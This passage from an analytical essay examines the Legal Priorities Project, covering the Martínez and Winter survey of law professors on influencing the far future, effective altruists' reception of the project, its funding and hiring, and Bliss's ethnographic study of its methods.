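The main evidence that law can help comes from a survey Martínez and Winter released in 2021. They questioned 516 legal academics at leading universities around the English-speaking world. Nearly nine in ten were professors, and four in five were at least somewhat liberal, according to Harris.

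One pair of questions asked the professors to rate, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protected the welfare of various groups and how much it should. For people living 100 or more years from now, the level they wanted was more than three times the level they thought existed. This gap was wider than for any other group, including animals and people in other countries. The professors still wanted the law to protect living people more than people in the far future. The level they chose for the far future was roughly what they thought living people already had, and they wanted living people to have more.

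These questions required no trade-offs, so a respondent could raise every group's score at once. Martínez and Winter found similar views among more than 1,000 American adults and wrote of a "democratic mandate". That goes too far, because people can want more protection for the future and still vote against the tax that would pay for it. Their later study, *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), partly answers this objection. They surveyed 2,938 laypeople in ten countries and found that, in some lawmaking scenarios, respondents put the interests of future people ahead of those of present people.

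Other questions dealt with whether the law can do anything. Of the professors, 74.5% agreed at least somewhat that there are predictable, feasible legal ways to influence the world 100 or more years from now, and 72% placed law among the most predictable and feasible means of doing so. The Environmental Law Institute gives the results for each area of law:

| Area | Agreed for 100+ years | Agreed for 1,000+ years |
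|---|---|---|
| Law as a whole | 74.5% | 40.9% |
| Environmental law | 86% | 55% |
| Constitutional law | 82% | 43% |
| Property law | 78% | 44% |
| International law | 77% | 47% |
| Tort law | 73% | 33% |
| Administrative law | 72% | 37% |
| Contract law | 64% | 33% |
| Criminal law | 63% | 32% |

Agreement that environmental law can influence the far future was 11.5 percentage points higher than agreement that law as a whole can. These answers are inconsistent, because environmental law is part of law, and anyone who thinks that it can influence the far future must also think that law can. If all 516 people answered both questions, at least 59 of them contradicted themselves.

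Winter called this one of the funniest results. He and Martínez suspected something like the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific claim more likely than a more general claim that it implies. The phrase "environmental law" brings to mind specific things, such as lawsuits and treaties, that "law" alone does not. If so, the professors were too confident about environmental law. Harris suggests instead that the abstract question made them underestimate law in general. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, so the true level of confidence could be higher or lower than 74.5%.

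Familiarity may also help explain the answers about particular risks. Agreement that law could help was highest for climate change, at 84%, and lowest for AI, at 56%. Winter pointed to the professors' better knowledge of climate change, but they had also seen far more climate law in action, as the number of climate lawsuits worldwide nearly doubled between 2017 and 2020. The low scores cast some doubt on the endangerment example, which applies criminal law, the lowest-rated area, to AI, the lowest-rated risk. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and law professors may think differently about AI now.

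All these figures are opinions. Legal training teaches professors what a court can order, but not how a rule made today will have affected society by 2125, and people who have spent their careers in law have some reason to think well of it. The Environmental Law Institute nevertheless offers the survey as evidence that law is a "transformative force in the climate crisis". Martínez and Winter were more careful, warning that legal scholars might be poor judges of long-term effects. They suggested asking forecasters the same questions, although forecasters have no track record over a century either.

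The Legal Priorities Project reported that several American law reviews had accepted the paper by the end of 2022, but the ten-country study still cites it as a working paper. Martínez and Winter (2023) also summarised the results in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

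Araújo and Koessler came closer to measuring effects in their case studies, where they found that practice often lagged behind the constitutional text. Martínez, Winter and Bystranowski do not appear to have published results from their planned experiments with judges.

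## How effective altruists received the argument

Winter took his method of ranking problems from effective altruism, so members of the movement already accepted it. They were more doubtful about law. One of Bliss's interviewees recalled the earlier view as "litigation is useless, law is useless". Law students had been told to take well-paid jobs and "earn to give", meaning donate much of their salary to effective charities.

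Some arithmetic supported the advice. GiveWell estimated that saving a life cost about $4,500, so a corporate lawyer who donated $45,000 a year would save about ten lives a year. Anyone who recommended legal work on the long-term future had to argue that it would do more good than that, but had no comparable figure.

Bliss notes that this was the opposite of the mistake scholars usually find in activist lawyers, who assume that society will change once they win a right in court. He thinks the remaining doubts may even have helped. The advocates he studied kept reminding each other that a new right for future generations might never be meaningfully enforced.

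By 2020 the advice was changing. In a talk at that year's EA Student Summit, O'Keefe (2020) described promising ways for law students and lawyers to do good, drawing partly on the founding of LPP. Bliss found that over the next few years effective altruists came to see much more value in legal and political work, although some hesitation remained.

### Approval on the forum

LPP announced most of its work on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers vote posts up or down and the votes of established users count for more. The forum's entry *Institute for Law and AI* gives these scores:

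| Post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of LPP | August 2020 | 179 | 13 |
| Research agenda | January 2021 | 58 | 4 |
| Working paper series | October 2021 | 60 | 0 |
| Writing competition on cost-benefit analysis | June 2022 | 104 | 8 |
| Winners of the competition | September 2022 | 18 | 0 |
| Annual report for 2022 | May 2023 | 76 | 2 |

Readers of the launch post liked seeing prioritisation brought to a new discipline, and one hoped that somebody would do the same for history. Several praised the website. One reader suggested that LPP recruit new law graduates whose firms had postponed their start dates because of the pandemic. LPP replied that it wanted to establish a reputation for good work before it grew. In comments on the research agenda, one reader admired its new term "pleasure risks", for outcomes that would prevent happiness on an astronomical scale, and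 another was interested in the section on institutional design.

These comments are about scope and presentation and do little to challenge the premises. They mostly do not address whether legal research can change the far future, which is the weakest step in the argument and the one that effective altruists had been sceptical about.

The points measure approval rather than agreement after scrutiny. A reader can vote for a launch in a second, but checking a research agenda takes hours, and the agenda got a third of the launch's points. The competition's winning papers got less than a fifth as many points as its announcement. Readers may have been more interested in specific opportunities to act than in legal theory. Another user's post about planned changes to how US agencies analyse regulations scored 163, nearly as much as LPP's launch.

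### Money, with reservations

Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, paid for the first two funding rounds of the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) on the advice of Effective Giving, which advises large donors. According to LPP's own figures, it had applied for 14 grants by the end of 2022. Funders had approved ten in full and three in part, and one was pending. LPP raised about $1.3 million in 2022 and spent about $1.1 million.

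Daniel Eth, a guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, examined the argument more critically than the forum's commenters had. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021), he explained why the fund was giving LPP $135,000 to hire two legal researchers and an operations specialist. He had skimmed the whole agenda, read a couple of sections closely and thought it was high quality. But he was "not completely sold" on LPP's plan to influence policymakers through academic research, because he thought principled academic arguments rarely cause a policy, even when politicians cite them to justify it.

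If Eth is right, a scholar could choose the most important question, answer it correctly and still change nothing. He supported the grant anyway because he thought the plan plausible enough to try. Failure would waste only a modest sum, and funders would learn something about the whole area from LPP's progress or lack of it. He also expected LPP to give longtermism academic credibility and help its own staff build careers. These are sensible reasons to fund an experiment, but they would apply to many new organisations with talented staff, and improving longtermism's reputation does not in itself protect anyone. LPP's later turn from journal articles to reports for decision-makers partly answers his objection.

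The thirteen successful applications are weaker evidence of support than the number suggests, because the judgments behind them were not all independent. LPP said it had relied mainly on large grantmakers within effective altruism, and some of these also funded each other. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $265,000 to LPP and $675,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund in the first half of 2021.

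LPP wanted to avoid depending on a handful of donors, but observed that this is hard "(almost) by definition" for an organisation working on neglected topics, since few people will pay for work on a problem that few care about.

The earning-to-give comparison also gives a rough standard for judging the money. At $4,500 a life, LPP's spending in 2022 could have saved about 240 people. Counting only the eight billion now alive, LPP would have had to lower the chance of extinction by about three in a hundred million to do as much good:

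240 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000003

That is a very low bar if legal research reduces the risk at all. But nobody could detect a change that small, so a funder has to rely on the argument. Some of the advocates Bliss interviewed remarked that $5,000 spent on an event about future generations could have saved a child's life, and they took this as a reason to scrutinise their plans harder.

### Many students, few professors

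LPP's one-week summer institute in Oxford in 2022 drew 473 applicants for 35 places. By LPP's count, 85% of them had little or no previous exposure to longtermism, which suggests that the subject appealed well beyond the movement.

Only 14 of the 35 people who attended had little or no exposure to longtermism. About 3% of the newcomers who applied ended up attending, compared with about 30% of the applicants who already knew something about longtermism. The second group may have written better applications. Still, most of the places went to people LPP had less need to reach, since it had designed the institute to reach people with less exposure.

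Four months after the institute, LPP asked participants what had come of it. One had declined an offer from a corporate law firm and was looking for policy work. Law students in the movement had once heard the opposite advice. LPP chose which answers to publish, so they show that the institute changed some plans but not how many.

Hiring senior scholars was much harder, and LPP called it the main bottleneck. In early 2022 LPP advertised four senior research posts, one of them visiting, and received 79 applications, including three from full professors and seven from associate professors. It made one offer, to Matthijs Maas, who accepted.

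The shortage came partly from LPP's own criteria. LPP wanted people already familiar with longtermism or existential risk, and it reported many highly qualified applicants but said that most were very new to its priorities. This preference is understandable, since the team had fewer than four full-time researchers and little time to train anyone. But it meant that LPP was mostly choosing among people who had already come across the argument, and an experienced outsider might have been better at finding its faults.

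The Unjournal, which pays experts to review research publicly, mainly in economics and quantitative social science, ran into a similar difficulty. In December 2024, David Reinstein and a lawyer colleague proposed extending its reviews to legal scholarship. They cited LPP's agenda as a guide to potentially high-impact research and planned to offer reviewers about $450. They were unsure whether experts could evaluate legal articles meaningfully, because a law professor had told them that the field has less of a "ground truth" than economics. An assistant professor warned that scholars would first need to be convinced "that anyone cares".

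A small team explored the idea in early 2025. In June 2026 The Unjournal said the pilot had not gone ahead, mainly because it was still looking for a senior or mid-career legal scholar to help lead the work. It built its prototype ranking of legal research instead, and would like to revive the pilot. Such reviews would help Winter's project by testing whether scholars can agree on which articles are likely to do good.

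In a talk summarised by McGill EA x Law, a group at McGill University, Bliss suggested that established academics hold back partly because academic incentives make it hard for them to move to the topics where they could do the most good. A professor with a reputation in contract law has a lot to lose by starting again on engineered pandemics. LPP did win over some academics. Amal Sethi of the University of Hamburg, who had taken part in its 2021 fellowship, co-hosted a conference on longtermism and the law in June 2022. The conference led to a symposium on Verfassungsblog, for which people connected with LPP wrote at least five articles.

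### What Bliss found inside LPP

Bliss's study is the fullest account of how these lawyers worked. He observed LPP's meetings, conducted 53 interviews over three years, attended more than twenty conferences and workshops, and had hundreds of hours of informal conversation. The people he studied belonged to more than two dozen organisations.

His main finding is that they had developed a distinct approach to social change, which he calls the "priorities methodology". Activist lawyers usually begin with a cause they care about or a community that asks for help, but these lawyers tried to begin without a cause and use the three tests to choose a problem. They then planned backwards from the goal. When judging a possible action, they allowed for the chance that a legislature would take up the issue anyway. Afterwards they were supposed to check the results and revise the plan.

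Richard Posner complained in 2004 that lawyers are trained to argue for a conclusion rather than test whether it is true, and he hoped law schools would produce lawyers who could think scientifically about catastrophe. Bliss presents the people he studied as examples of what Posner wanted, although they generally lacked the scientific training Posner recommended.

Bliss was struck by how willing the effective altruists he observed were to disagree. People in meetings would ask for a round of counterarguments, and they often debated at length whether existential risk mattered at all. He noted more questioning of assumptions than he was used to in academia. But he also cites some critics who find the wider movement inhospitable to doubts about its method or the priority it gives to AI. These accounts could both be right, since people who share a method can argue freely about its conclusions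 and seldom question the method itself.

Bliss disclosed that he became close to the group, whose strategy discussions he later joined. He presented early findings to the team several times and invited the people he had studied to comment on a draft. He acknowledged that this rapport probably influenced some of his interpretations. LPP's annual report lists him as a senior research fellow on a one-year residency and includes his article among LPP's own papers, although a University of Denver professorship funded the study.

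The study is still useful because Bliss saw internal documents and heard arguments that an outsider would not have, and he reports unflattering things about the group. However, people may behave better than usual when they know someone is watching, and he had no similar organisation to compare with LPP. His study is good evidence of how LPP wanted to reason and often did, but it cannot show that this reasoning led to better choices, because he did not measure what the choices achieved.

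The method also had drawbacks. One interviewee said that an organisation has to commit to a path for a while instead of changing direction every few weeks. In its own report, LPP listed a related problem among its mistakes in 2022, saying that discussions of how its work would bring about change had dragged on for months and that staff sometimes found it difficult to connect their goals to the organisation's.

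### Careful thinking and popular appeal

The habits that Bliss admired make it hard to build a large movement. Successful movements usually offer certainty, strong feelings and a shared identity, often with an obvious opponent. The advocates he met distrusted all of these. They were suspicious of anyone who sounded too sure, and many hesitated to call themselves effective altruists. One remembered colleagues in animal welfare crying together in meetings and found nothing like it in work on existential risk. Another gave money to fight global poverty because "my heart is there", though they found the reasoning for longtermism more convincing.

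Effective altruists already had to compromise when they spoke to outsiders. One interviewee said that policymakers dislike the movement's constant talk of uncertainty, so advocates have to "speak a different dialect". That may be necessary, but an advocate who leaves out the doubts asks the policymaker to be more confident in a conclusion than the advocate is.

Scholars of social change generally advise lawyers to work within a broad movement, because public support makes court victories last and keeps the lawyers accountable. Social Change Lab, a nonprofit research group, gave similar advice and strongly recommended setting up protest organisations. Bliss left open how far the advocates should follow this advice. He recommended that they bring in a wider range of people and expect their culture to adapt as they grew, while keeping a core group that would not compromise on the method.

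Winter argues for variety partly because of who the advocates were. A 2020 survey he cites found that about 70% of effective altruists were male and 76% were white. He suggests that people with privileged backgrounds may grasp present suffering less fully, and so turn more readily to the distant future. But in one of his examples, an LPP member from Kenya ran an eleven-week fellowship for about sixty law students in Nairobi, some of whom at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" given the poverty, hunger and corruption around them. By the end, according to the organiser's own survey, the fellows rated people in the far future as the group deserving the most concern. The argument can evidently persuade people who live close to serious hardship, although a teacher's end-of-course survey is weak evidence that they stayed persuaded.

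When Bliss was asked at McGill whether effective altruists impose their priorities on other countries, he replied that most policies lack evidence, whereas effective altruists have specific goals and reasons to think they can reach them. He conceded that they might push for things local people do not see as a priority. His defence is stronger for malaria nets, whose effects researchers can measure, than for laws meant to prevent extinction.

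Keeping a small core within a larger movement is a reasonable compromise, but it would bring back the problem of accountability. If the core chose the priorities and everyone else campaigned for them, the new members would not have much say. If they did have a say, the core could no longer change course so easily. A mass movement that had spent years demanding rights for future generations would have struggled to turn to American AI law as quickly as LPP did.
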